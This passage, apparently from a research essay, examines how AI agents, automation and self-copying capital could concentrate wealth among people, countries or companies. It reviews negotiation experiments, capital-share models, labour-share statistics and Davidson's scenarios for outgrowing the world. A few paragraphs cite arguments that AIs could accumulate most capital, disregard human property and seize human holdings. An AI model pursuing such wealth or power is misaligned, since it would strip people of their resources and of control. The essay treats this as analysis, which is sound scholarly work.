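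The same person completed about two more deals with Opus, the stronger agent, than with Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a user roughly an eighth of the price in either role. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once the researchers adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

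The participants didn't notice the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred Haiku's. A split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time even if the two were equally good. People may find it hard to spot a bad deal when they never see the deal another agent would have made. If so, they would have little reason to leave a weaker agent the way customers usually leave a bad service.

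This was a small, friendly market of volunteer colleagues, and larger purchases might turn out differently because people check them more carefully. But the gap between the two models was similar to the gap between the best closed and open-weight models. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.5 scores about 150 and Haiku 4.5 about 143, while the best closed and open-weight models differed by an average of 8 points in early 2026. Someone relying on a free model could therefore face a gap of about this size when dealing with someone who paid for the best, though the index measures general ability rather than skill at haggling.

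Simulated markets give similar results. *The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 study by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, had AI buyers and sellers negotiate over consumer goods, and different models got significantly different results for the people they represented. Some models also overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. In *Magentic Marketplace*, also from 2025, Microsoft researchers built a market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable as offering something better. A business could therefore profit by buying faster hardware without improving what it sold. More capable shopping agents might not have this bias, so the result is better evidence of how a market can go wrong than of how a market of superintelligent agents would behave.

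### Designing the market

The rules of a market affect how much a better agent can gain. Project Deal had no fixed negotiating procedure, which left plenty of room for skill, whereas in a shop with fixed prices, weak and strong agents pay the same for the same item.

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a 2025 paper by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes that people design such rules before agents take over much of the economy. It classifies agent economies by whether someone planned them or they emerged on their own, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily money and shocks pass between them and the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is drifting towards a vast, unplanned and highly permeable agent economy, which could worsen inequality and spread financial crises. They suggest auctions in which every person's agent starts with the same amount of a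 virtual currency, and "mission economies" in which agents earn rewards for work towards a shared public goal.

Suppose 1,000 people want 100 appointments with a medical specialist. Each person's agent gets 100 credits to spend on this and other scarce services, and nobody can buy more, so the rich have no advantage. Someone in severe pain might bid 80 credits for an appointment, while someone with a mild complaint might bid 10. If people could sell their credits for cash, the rich could outbid everyone again, though the sellers would at least receive the money.

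Giving people equal credits does not make their agents equally capable. If winners pay what they bid, a clever agent might predict that 41 credits will be enough and save the other 39. If the organisers instead charge every winner the highest losing bid, an agent has little to gain from guessing what others will do. It can bid what the appointment is worth to its user, and a cheap agent can do that nearly as well as an expensive one. A better agent may still be better at finding out what its user wants.

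In *Distributional AGI Safety* (also 2025), Tomašev and other colleagues argue that general intelligence might first appear in a network of narrower agents that buy skills from one another, rather than in a single system. One agent might collect data, another analyse it and a third write up the result, completing a task that none could do alone. The paper recommends that such agents trade inside closed or partly closed markets, with auditable records, reputation scores and human oversight. These protections could themselves concentrate power, because a market's operator can use entry rules or reputation scores to favour established companies over newcomers, even if it owns no agents.

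### Altman's small-business boom

In an August 2026 interview, Sam Altman predicted that AI would produce the greatest boom ever in people starting small businesses, but said it would arrive more slowly than he once thought (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI...*). The evidence so far fits this slower forecast, since more people are starting ventures alone but most American firms still don't use AI.

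Most individual use has had little to do with business. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academic economists, found that messages unrelated to work had risen to more than 70% of the total by the middle of that year. Nearly 80% of conversations were for practical advice, information or writing. The study suggests that giving a billion people a capable assistant does not turn very many of them into entrepreneurs, although it predates the most capable agents, which can do much more of the work of running a business.

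Even a real boom could leave most of the income with large suppliers. If a million people each started a business that took in $30,000 a year, their combined sales would be $30 billion, less than half of what Anthropic alone was earning by August. They would also have to pay for AI. If several open models could do the job, they would pay little more than the cost of running one and keep most of what they earned. If they needed the newest closed model, its developer could raise the price enough to take much of their profit.

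## What happens to wealth when machines replace labour

Apart from government payments, people get income by working or by owning things. Almost every adult can work, while many own next to nothing, so wages spread income far more widely than ownership does. If machines did all the work, most income would go to whoever owned the machines. Economists disagree about how far wages would shrink as a share of income, and about whether the gap between the largest fortunes and the rest would then keep widening.

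### What more machines do to the capital share

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. Capital here means everything productive besides labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. Whether the share rises or falls as machines multiply depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms increase their capital per worker by about σ%.

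When σ is below 1, extra machines soon run short of people to use them, and the return on each one falls so fast that owners end up with a smaller share of income. When σ is above 1, extra machines remain useful without many extra workers, and the owners' share grows. Suppose σ stays constant, and competition pays workers and owners what the last hour of work and the last machine add to output. Then

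capital share ÷ labour share = *c* × (*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where *K*/*L* is capital per worker and *c* is a constant. If owners start with a third of all income, the left-hand side is 0.5. Now let capital per worker rise a hundredfold while technology stays the same. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.005 and the capital share to about 0.5%. With σ at 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio rises tenfold to 5 and the capital share reaches about 83%. The table gives the other results as multiples of their starting levels.

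| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share afterwards | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| Output per worker | × 1.5 | × 4.6 | × 16 |
| Wages | × 2.2 | × 4.6 | × 4 |
| Total income of capital owners | × 0.02 | × 4.6 | × 40 |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 2, a hundredfold increase in capital quadruples wages but cuts the workers' share of income from 67% to 17%. When σ is 0.5, the same increase cuts the owners' income to about 2% of what it was. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds higher wages and a lower labour share, using a more detailed model. In that model, 10% more AI capital raises wages by about 0.35% and output by about 1.38%, so the labour share falls by about 1%.

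### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a reckless heir destroys large fortunes. The rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so their capital grows faster. In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a world with advanced AI.

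They object that saving by the rich is self-reinforcing only if σ is above 1. They imagine a desert in which a few people own all the oases. One owner who digs a new oasis earns more, but if all of them keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else benefits. Capital has historically followed the same pattern. As it accumulated, workers became the scarce resource and their wages rose.

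Trammell and Patel cite a 2019 review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries with equally advanced technology, capital also tends to earn a smaller share of income in those with more capital per worker. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, by contrast, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. Growth in the leading economies has also been roughly steady for centuries, but it should have accelerated if machines could already multiply without workers.

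Piketty's evidence for a high σ came from Britain and France. In the middle of the twentieth century, both had less capital relative to output than before or since, and the capital share also dipped. If σ had been below 1, scarcer capital would have earned a larger share. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who excluded housing, corrected for depreciation and prices, and found that the capital stock and the capital share had moved in opposite directions.

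### From full automation to diverging fortunes

Full automation means that machines can do every task in production. Trammell and Patel use a slightly looser definition, in which every product has a machine-made version or close substitute, and capital is abundant. People might still work, and even earn a lot, but a shortage of labour would no longer limit production. Robots would therefore stay useful as their numbers grew, and the share of income going to their owners would approach 100%.

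The distribution of income would then follow the distribution of ownership. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. If everyone held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income coefficient to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

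Trammell and Patel expect the true figure to be higher because poorer people own assets that would gain little value. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Company shares would gain much more. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%. The distribution of these shares alone implies a Gini coefficient of about 0.9, and they think the true coefficient is well above that because holdings within the top 1% are also very unequal.

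If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and avoided sudden losses, inequality would settle at a high level, perhaps 0.95. Trammell and Patel doubt that people would save equally or earn equal returns. If capital earns 15% a year, a family that spends a fifth of that income grows its fortune by 12% a year, while one that spends a third grows it by 10%. If the two start out equal, the thriftier family is 2.5 times as rich after 50 years and about 37 times as rich after 200. Today, saving by the rich limits such gaps because it pushes returns down and wages up, but this would no longer happen under full automation.

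Unequal returns have the same effect as unequal saving. Rich investors can spread the cost of good advice over more money and buy into private companies during their years of fastest growth. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Trammell and Patel link this to the growing value of proprietary technology, which outsiders find hard to assess. Anthropic, for instance, became a leading AI developer before the public could buy its shares. AI could narrow the gap in returns by valuing such firms for small investors or pooling their savings, but Trammell and Patel do not expect it to close completely.

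New fortunes have also displaced some old ones. Founders with little capital sometimes build huge companies, and heirs sometimes squander what they inherit. If AI did the founders' work, the gains from new companies would go to investors instead. A family that spent its capital could never earn it back by working, so rich families would have a strong reason to restrict their heirs' spending through trusts, or perhaps through AI systems committed to a fixed plan. A child's place in the wealth distribution would depend on how much the parents owned per child and how much of it they passed on. Trammell and Patel conclude that essentially the only way to stop the divergence would be a steep, progressive and global tax on capital.

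### Christiano on frozen shares

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued earlier that machine intelligence could keep the distribution of resources stable for a very long time. He began with a model in which whoever controls resources today also controls whatever those resources produce, though he thought this had plainly been false so far. If everyone reinvested everything, total resources would grow, but a person with 1% would still have 1%. If some people spent more, their shares would shrink until the most patient investors held nearly everything, and the distribution would then stay stable.

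According to Christiano, the model fails today mainly because people are the most valuable resource and no generation has much control over the next, which is why the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on the present. But people can own machines, and can understand and design them far better than they can their own descendants. Once machines do the work, the model could become nearly true.

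Christiano tracked which values resources serve, such as one person's self-interest or concern for everyone's welfare, rather than which families hold the resources. In his account, the transition could also give a large and lasting share to machines whose values are alien to humans. He thought all this plausible but far from certain. Shares would keep diverging as long as the rich earned higher returns in Trammell and Patel's account, but they eventually settle in Christiano's. In both accounts, the distribution at the time of the transition is unusually important.

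### Whether labour's share could fall to zero

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) describes two ways a rising capital share could reach 100%, though it need not. Machines might become perfect substitutes for people at every task (an infinite σ), so that nobody would pay a person more than a machine cost for the same work. Alternatively, people might remain somewhat useful while capital grew without limit, until income from capital dwarfed their wages. This requires a σ above 1 and a return on capital that stays high enough for people to keep investing, however much capital they already have.

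The earlier example with σ at 2 shows how hard that condition is to meet. Suppose capital is initially worth three years of output and earns a third of income, a return of about 11% a year before depreciation. If 5% of the capital wears out each year and savers require a 3% return after depreciation, they stop adding to it when the return falls to 8%. With technology unchanged, capital per worker would therefore only triple, rather than grow a hundredfold, and the capital share would stop at about 46%.

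Albrecht expects AI capital to need a much higher return. Rapid progress makes last year's chips obsolete, so he thinks they could plausibly lose 30% of their value a year. Adding 3% to compensate investors for waiting, capital would have to earn 33% a year forever. If it ever earned less, the capital share might stop rising at 50%, 70% or 80%. Even an economy where labour's share eventually fell to zero would pass through such a stage, and Albrecht complains that Trammell and Patel skip it.

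One answer is that capital able to copy itself could earn far more than 33%. If a robot factory could build a second one within a year, the return would be around 100%. Obsolescence also differs from wear, because it lowers a machine's value without reducing its output. If next year's chip does twice as much for the same price, this year's chip loses about half its value but computes as much as before, and each dollar invested next year buys twice the capacity. Continued progress could therefore push the return on new investment above 33%.

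Land, energy or minerals might still run short. Trammell and Patel estimate that at most about 5% of income goes to natural resources today, and assume this share would eventually approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. Machines would then stop accumulating, but the income would go to the owners of land and minerals rather than to workers.

Even Albrecht's middle scenario could be very unequal. Suppose the capital share stops at 80%, wages have a Gini coefficient of 0.4, capital income has one of 0.75, and the people with the highest wages also own the most capital. The coefficient for total income would then be their weighted average, 0.68, which is higher than South Africa's record. Labour would keep a fifth of income, so wages and ordinary economic policy would still matter. His objection is strongest against the claim that "approximately everything" must end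 up with the owners of capital.

### Demand for human work

Ben Thompson doubts that demand for people would disappear. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, he points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and 1% did two centuries later. Machines made food cheap, and people moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Thompson expects this to happen again because people want other people as performers, artists and partners. In January 2026, OpenAI's AI video app, Sora, ranked 59th in Apple's App Store, behind at least ten social apps built mainly around humans.

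The farming comparison helps only if machines cannot also do the new jobs. Displaced farm workers moved to factories and offices because machines could not yet do that work, but under full automation machines could do any new job as soon as it appeared. Thompson's better point is that people value some work because a human does it. Trammell's follow-up essay, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought), accepts that some goods are "human-intrinsic". Part of what people buy at a concert is the presence of human musicians, even if robots could play just as well. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move towards a "relational sector" made up of such work, partly because people want things that are exclusive and confer status.

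Total wages would then depend on how much people spent on such goods as they grew richer. Suppose output rises a hundredfold and people spend 10% of all income on human work. The labour share falls from 67% to 10%, but total wages are 15 times as high. If the owners of capital instead reinvest 90% of the economy's income in machines, and people spend 10% of the rest on human work, the labour share is only 1% and total wages are just 1.5 times as high. Patel made a similar point in reply to critics, saying he does not see why sports and restaurants would hold back the construction of a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around a star.

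Wages might also go to very few people. Thompson gives podcasting as an example of a new job, but a podcast can reach millions of listeners at almost no extra cost, so a few hosts can meet most of the demand. Nursing, teaching and live music would employ many more people for the same spending. But if only the owners of capital could afford much of this work, most people would compete to serve a small number of customers.

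Thompson also asks whether inequality would matter if everyone could have every material comfort. This question is about absolute and relative poverty, and it bears more on fairness than on capital's share of income.

### Whether property would survive superintelligence

All these calculations assume that people keep what they own. Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI with such extraordinary abilities still obeying humans and the property law of 2025. Mowshowitz makes this his main objection in *Dos Capital*, where he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on legal titles against a superintelligence to writing a claim of ownership in crayon and waving it at the sea. Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but thinks they rely on several they never state: that humans survive, remain the main owners of capital, invest sensibly among minds much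 cleverer than their own, and live under laws that protect property on any scale.

Some people have suggested allowing AIs to own property, which would give them a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz replies that AIs instructed to maximise returns would outdo human investors and end up with all the capital. Trammell and Patel's own arithmetic supports him. If AIs start with 1% of the world's wealth and theirs grows by 20% a year while human wealth grows by 10%, they will own half of the total after about 53 years without stealing anything. Mowshowitz adds that once AIs held most of the wealth, they might respect one another's property but seize what humans still had. If the law instead barred AIs from owning anything, they would find it hard to do business.

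Trammell and Patel could accept much of this, since they explore what follows if Piketty's model holds when production is automated. Their argument then covers only futures in which humans keep control of AI and the law still protects property. Even in those futures, a government could change the law. Mowshowitz expects that voters who kept real power would redistribute wealth on a massive scale as inequality became extreme. If a small group kept control instead, he expects it to keep most of the wealth and hand out some of the rest. The largest fortunes would therefore depend on political power as well as rates of return.

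### Automation and the return to wealth

Economists have tested parts of this argument on the less dramatic automation of recent decades. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) models an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks that workers used to do. This automation can raise the capital share even when σ is below 1, because it changes which tasks machines can do as well as how many machines there are.

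In a model by Moll and colleagues, families build up wealth until a shock, such as a failed business or a spendthrift heir, takes them back to zero. Automation increases firms' demand for capital. In many standard models, savers supply it at an unchanged return, so workers eventually receive the gain through higher wages. Moll and colleagues instead assume that savers supply more capital only if the return is permanently higher. Fortunes therefore grow faster between shocks, and the gap between the richest and everyone else widens. Some of the gain from automation also goes to owners of capital instead of workers, so wages can stagnate or fall.

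The model describes top incomes with a measure η, where the richest fraction *q* of people receive a share

*q*^(1 − η)

of the total. In its simplest version, η equals the capital share after depreciation. A capital share of 1 would then give everything to an arbitrarily small group, much as Trammell and Patel predict. The simplest version greatly understates today's inequality, so Moll and colleagues add risky investments. When they then automate routine jobs to match the fall in the American labour share since 1980, η rises from 0.54 to 0.65. If the formula held for the whole population, the top 1% would go from about 12% of income to about 20%.

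That is about three quarters of the rise in top-income inequality that Piketty and two colleagues estimated from American data. Moll and colleagues also found that the return on investors' wealth had risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980. The increase was 1.5 to 3.5 points when measured against the return needed for a fortune to grow as fast as the economy. The data fit their account, but market power or tax changes could also have raised returns.

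Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, adapted the model to AI using survey data on 28,588 British workers. Unlike earlier automation, AI exposes high earners more than low earners. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income have jobs that are highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. In the main simulation, AI lowers the Gini coefficient for wages by 1.73 percentage points, or about 0.017, because it displaces well-paid workers and makes the economy more productive for everyone else. The Gini coefficient for wealth rises by 7.18 points because these well-paid workers also own the most capital and earn more from it. For earlier automation, the model's estimates are increases of 2.05 points for wages and 6.89 for wealth.

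The fall in wage inequality is less certain than the rise in wealth inequality. If AI replaces some of what highly paid workers do but also makes them more productive, wage inequality falls less or may not fall at all, while wealth inequality still rises markedly. Wealth inequality rises even more when Rockall and colleagues let firms choose how much AI to adopt, because firms save the most by automating expensive work. They assume that AI affects as much work as earlier automation did, so their estimates are for a modest change, not full automation. They also leave out the self-employed and entrepreneurs, some of whom could gain a great deal from owning AI businesses.

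### Workers' share of American income in 2026

American workers received 52.7% of business output outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). In the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose by only 0.7%. The Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, uses a broader measure, which compares pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy. On that measure, 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

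Most of the decline came before modern AI. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, shows that the labour share stayed close to 63% through the late twentieth century and then fell from the early 2000s. The drop since the pandemic resembles the drops that followed recessions before 2000. It happened within industries, so a shift towards industries that employ few people cannot explain it. The researchers list technology, the rise of very large firms and higher profit margins among the possible causes of the long decline. Any of these could lower the labour share, so the decline does not prove that σ has risen above 1.

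Some of the fall in labour's share of income may come from the way statisticians count income. Jared Bernstein, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, cites an estimate by the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of the fall reflects tax changes that encouraged business owners, such as doctors and consultants, to take pay for their work as profit. Bernstein thinks the rest shows that workers have lost ground.

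Import duties have also distorted the most recent figures. The official measure divides pay by output including taxes on production and imports, so a rise in those taxes lowers the labour share even if companies keep no more. The economist Joel Prakken removed the taxes in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026). On his measure, the share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 but had not fallen further by early 2026, more than three years after the launch of ChatGPT. Prakken expects a falling labour share to be the clearest sign that AI agents are replacing workers, but he had not yet seen that sign. His data stop two quarters before the latest official figure.

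Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports a similar view from Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon. Daco attributes recent productivity gains mostly to older automation, cost-cutting and investment, but he sees no reason why the labour share should stop falling at 50%. In the 1990s, a few technology companies gained first, before cheaper software made other firms more productive and wages rose. AI requires far more spending on equipment, so the equipment's owners could keep the gains for longer.

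## Whether one country or company can outgrow the rest of the world

The country leading in AI might grow so much faster than the others that it ended up producing nearly all the world's output, without attacking anyone. Rich families' share of wealth grows in a similar way if they save more than others and earn higher returns. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether a country or a single company could outgrow the rest of the world like this.

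### When size brings faster growth

Countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep their relative sizes. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and that ratio would be the same after both grew by 2% a year for a century.

Davidson expects advanced AI to change this, because a country could then turn its output directly into more labour. It would build more chips and robots, they would produce more output, and that would pay for still more chips and robots. He argues that growth would therefore speed up as an economy got larger, and illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

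*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*).

Here *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time, and the growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output. Suppose *k* is 0.001 and two economies start with outputs of 30 and 20. At first they grow by 3% and 2% per period. After 30 periods, the larger produces 30 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 300, and the smaller produces 20 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 50. The ratio of their outputs has risen from 1.5 to 6. About three periods later, the larger economy accounts for 99% of their combined output.

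The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, 16.7 periods later. As with one AI project's lead over another, the gap widens while growth accelerates but closes if the leader reaches a limit and stops growing.

Davidson thinks output would need to double every couple of years for one country to reach 99%, and finds it plausible that advanced technology could eventually double it in weeks. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, finds that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically. Davidson's argument also requires growth to keep accelerating and to depend on each economy's own size. If every automated economy instead settled at a steady 18% a year, their relative sizes would again stay fixed.

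### Trade and foreign suppliers

The equation treats each country as isolated, but countries trade, so Davidson thinks the size of the trading bloc matters more. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries producing the other three quarters traded with one another, they would outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

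Davidson thinks the leader in AI could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States produces 25% of world output, a third as much as everyone else combined. If that ratio rose eightfold, to eight thirds, its share would be 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. China might also pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge amount of new industry.

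Other models give much less dramatic results. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, combine population forecasts with different speeds of automation. Even when capital's share of income grows ten times as fast as it has recently, the United States never gets close to producing half of world output. It produces 25.3% in 2100, compared with China's 16.9%, and stays ahead because it keeps a technological edge and attracts capital.

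A leader with more than half of world output could stop trading, but no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. If the leader had been producing 60 units and everyone else 40, they would then produce 20 and 13.3, so the leader would still have 60% of the total. If its output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to stop trading to win terms that let it keep outgrowing the others.

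This works only if the break cuts both sides' output by about the same proportion. If the leader's output fell by two thirds, from 60 to 20, while everyone else's fell by only one third, from 40 to 26.7, the others would outgrow the leader.

### Whether others could copy the leader

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection from technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventor to others by sale, copying, leaks or theft. Others can copy discoveries that the leader has to make itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with extra computation. Rivals can also buy a robot and take it apart to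 learn how it works.

The leading country's companies would have good reason to spread its technology abroad. In one of Davidson's examples, the United States has superintelligent AI, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are elsewhere. American AI companies can make a lot of money by showing German workers how to build advanced robots with existing machines. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany. If several AI companies compete for the work, the German factories might keep most of the profit.

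To prevent this, the American government would have to ban very profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run and might drive customers to Chinese companies. Davidson thinks prevention would take a large, coordinated effort. Such an effort might come from a small group that had seized power, or from the United States and its allies extending their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

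Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, expects diffusion to matter much less. People leak, spy and copy at human speed. If technology advances 100 times as fast as normal and a rival's engineers need two years to copy a product, the leader will have made what would normally be 200 years of progress by the time they finish. Once AI does all the research, rivals also can't get important secrets by bribing or hiring employees, because no human employees will know them. He thinks it would be much easier to stop AI systems from leaking than to stop everyone in an industry.

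Davidson replies that the followers would have AI too. Copying a product is usually easier than inventing it, so he sees no reason why AI would speed up invention more than copying. The disagreement is therefore largely about how good the followers' AI would be. If they could rent the leader's best models, they might keep up. If their models were six months behind during a very rapid takeoff, a product could be obsolete by the time they copied it.

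Kokotajlo originally reasoned that because a technological lead of 30 years was enough to dominate others after the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between four months and three years would be enough if progress ran 10 to 100 times faster. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* corrects a mistake in this argument by pointing out that the lead also shrinks when everyone speeds up. Suppose a country has 30 secret ideas and its rival learns 10 new ideas a year, so the country is three years ahead. If the rival starts learning 100 ideas a year, the same 30 secrets give the country a lead of less than four months, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

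How quickly the lead shrinks depends on how much of the progress is public. If everyone kept every discovery secret, the leader would stay the same number of years ahead, as in Davidson's equation. If 90% of new ideas came from public research, both sides would benefit from them and the lead would shrink quickly. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

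### Why a winning bloc might split

Davidson's last objection is that a group that outgrows everyone else could then exclude some of its own members. If 100 people each control 1% of the economy, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and 14 of the 26 to the other 12. Anyone who saw this coming might refuse to join the first bloc, even though joining would make them richer for a while.

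Davidson gives four reasons why a bloc might go ahead anyway. Its members might accept the risk, share an ideology that none of them would abandon, or use AI to make promises they could not break. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. He finds the shared ideology and the single government the most convincing. But a government could prevent a breakaway only if it still controlled its largest companies, and one of those companies might itself be trying to outgrow the world.

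### One company against the world

A company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. In Davidson's scenario, it automates AI research before anyone else and uses its temporary lead to buy up most of the world's AI chips. It might also sabotage its competitors or lobby for rules that hold them back. It would then control nearly all of the world's high-quality thinking.

To produce more than half of the world's output, the company would also need factories, robots, mines and power stations. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, so even spending $1 trillion a year would leave the company far short of half. It would have to build machines that could make more machines, and do so before a competitor caught up in AI.

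Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months left. Its final total depends on how long the capital takes to double.

| Time to double | Capital after nine months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion |
| 2 months | $23 trillion |
| 3 months | $8 trillion |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion |

Only monthly doubling is fast enough. Davidson himself estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AI reached human level. At that rate, the company, starting with $1 trillion, would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing. That starting sum is also generous, since the whole AI industry now spends roughly that much on chips and data centres in a year.

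The company would have to avoid government intervention throughout, and a government would have strong reasons to intervene, because anyone who can build factories that quickly can probably build weapons too. But a company is better than a country at refusing sales that would help its rivals, so diffusion would be less of a problem. Davidson concludes that a company could conceivably outgrow the world but probably would not.

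He later decided this was somewhat too pessimistic, because the nine months should start when AI has finished improving its own software, rather than when it first matches people. By then the AI would be far more capable and might have worked out how to make robots that copy themselves much faster. The rest of the world would still have an enormous head start in physical capital.

### Taking resources in space

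Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured most of the rest could have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined, although it might run short of materials.

Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose one country produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually it runs out of important things to invent, and the others catch up technologically. But if it has by then taken 90% of the solar system's energy and materials, it still has nine times as much as everyone else combined. *How to make the future better* warns that a single company could gain a permanent advantage in the same way.

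Davidson is unsure whether the leader could take more than its share of resources. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of them, especially if others saw the danger and moved quickly. The outcome depends on how long the leader's head start is relative to its machines' doubling time. If two countries launch identical self-copying robots a year apart, and the robots double every year until they fill the solar system, the first country gets two thirds. If the robots double every month, it has 4,096 times as many robots as its rival and gets more than 99.9%.

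The United States already has a large lead in reaching space. SpaceX launched more than 80% of the mass put into orbit in 2025, according to Pethokoukis (2026) in *SpaceX and the economics of space*. In a discussion introduced by Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack considered why SpaceX's Starship rocket could raise the American share of launch capacity to about 99%. They also considered other advantages of going first, such as taking scarce orbital positions and using materials already in space instead of launching them from Earth. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking spacecraft, or attacking launch sites.

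In a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Davidson guessed that the economy could grow so much on Earth that one country would dominate before it needed to expand into space. Space would then prolong that dominance rather than cause it.

Current law does not clearly prevent one country or company from taking most of the resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have joined, forbids countries to claim the Moon or any other part of outer space as territory. It is unclear about whether a company may own what it mines there. A 2015 American law gives American citizens that right, and a few other countries have passed similar laws. A country could also collect most of the Sun's energy without claiming to own the space around its solar panels. Any member can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

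### Why poorer countries might stop catching up

For poorer countries, the main question is whether they could keep closing the gap with richer ones. Cheap labour has been their main advantage. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to concentrate on growing rice. It built up manufacturing instead, sold goods made by low-paid workers to richer countries, and gradually moved on to more complex products. Much of East Asia grew rich this way. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could prevent other countries from doing the same. If a robot in Ohio could sew a shirt for less than a person anywhere, low wages would no longer attract factories.

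Their model shows that some countries could become poorer even as the world becomes richer. World output is

*Y* = *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α),

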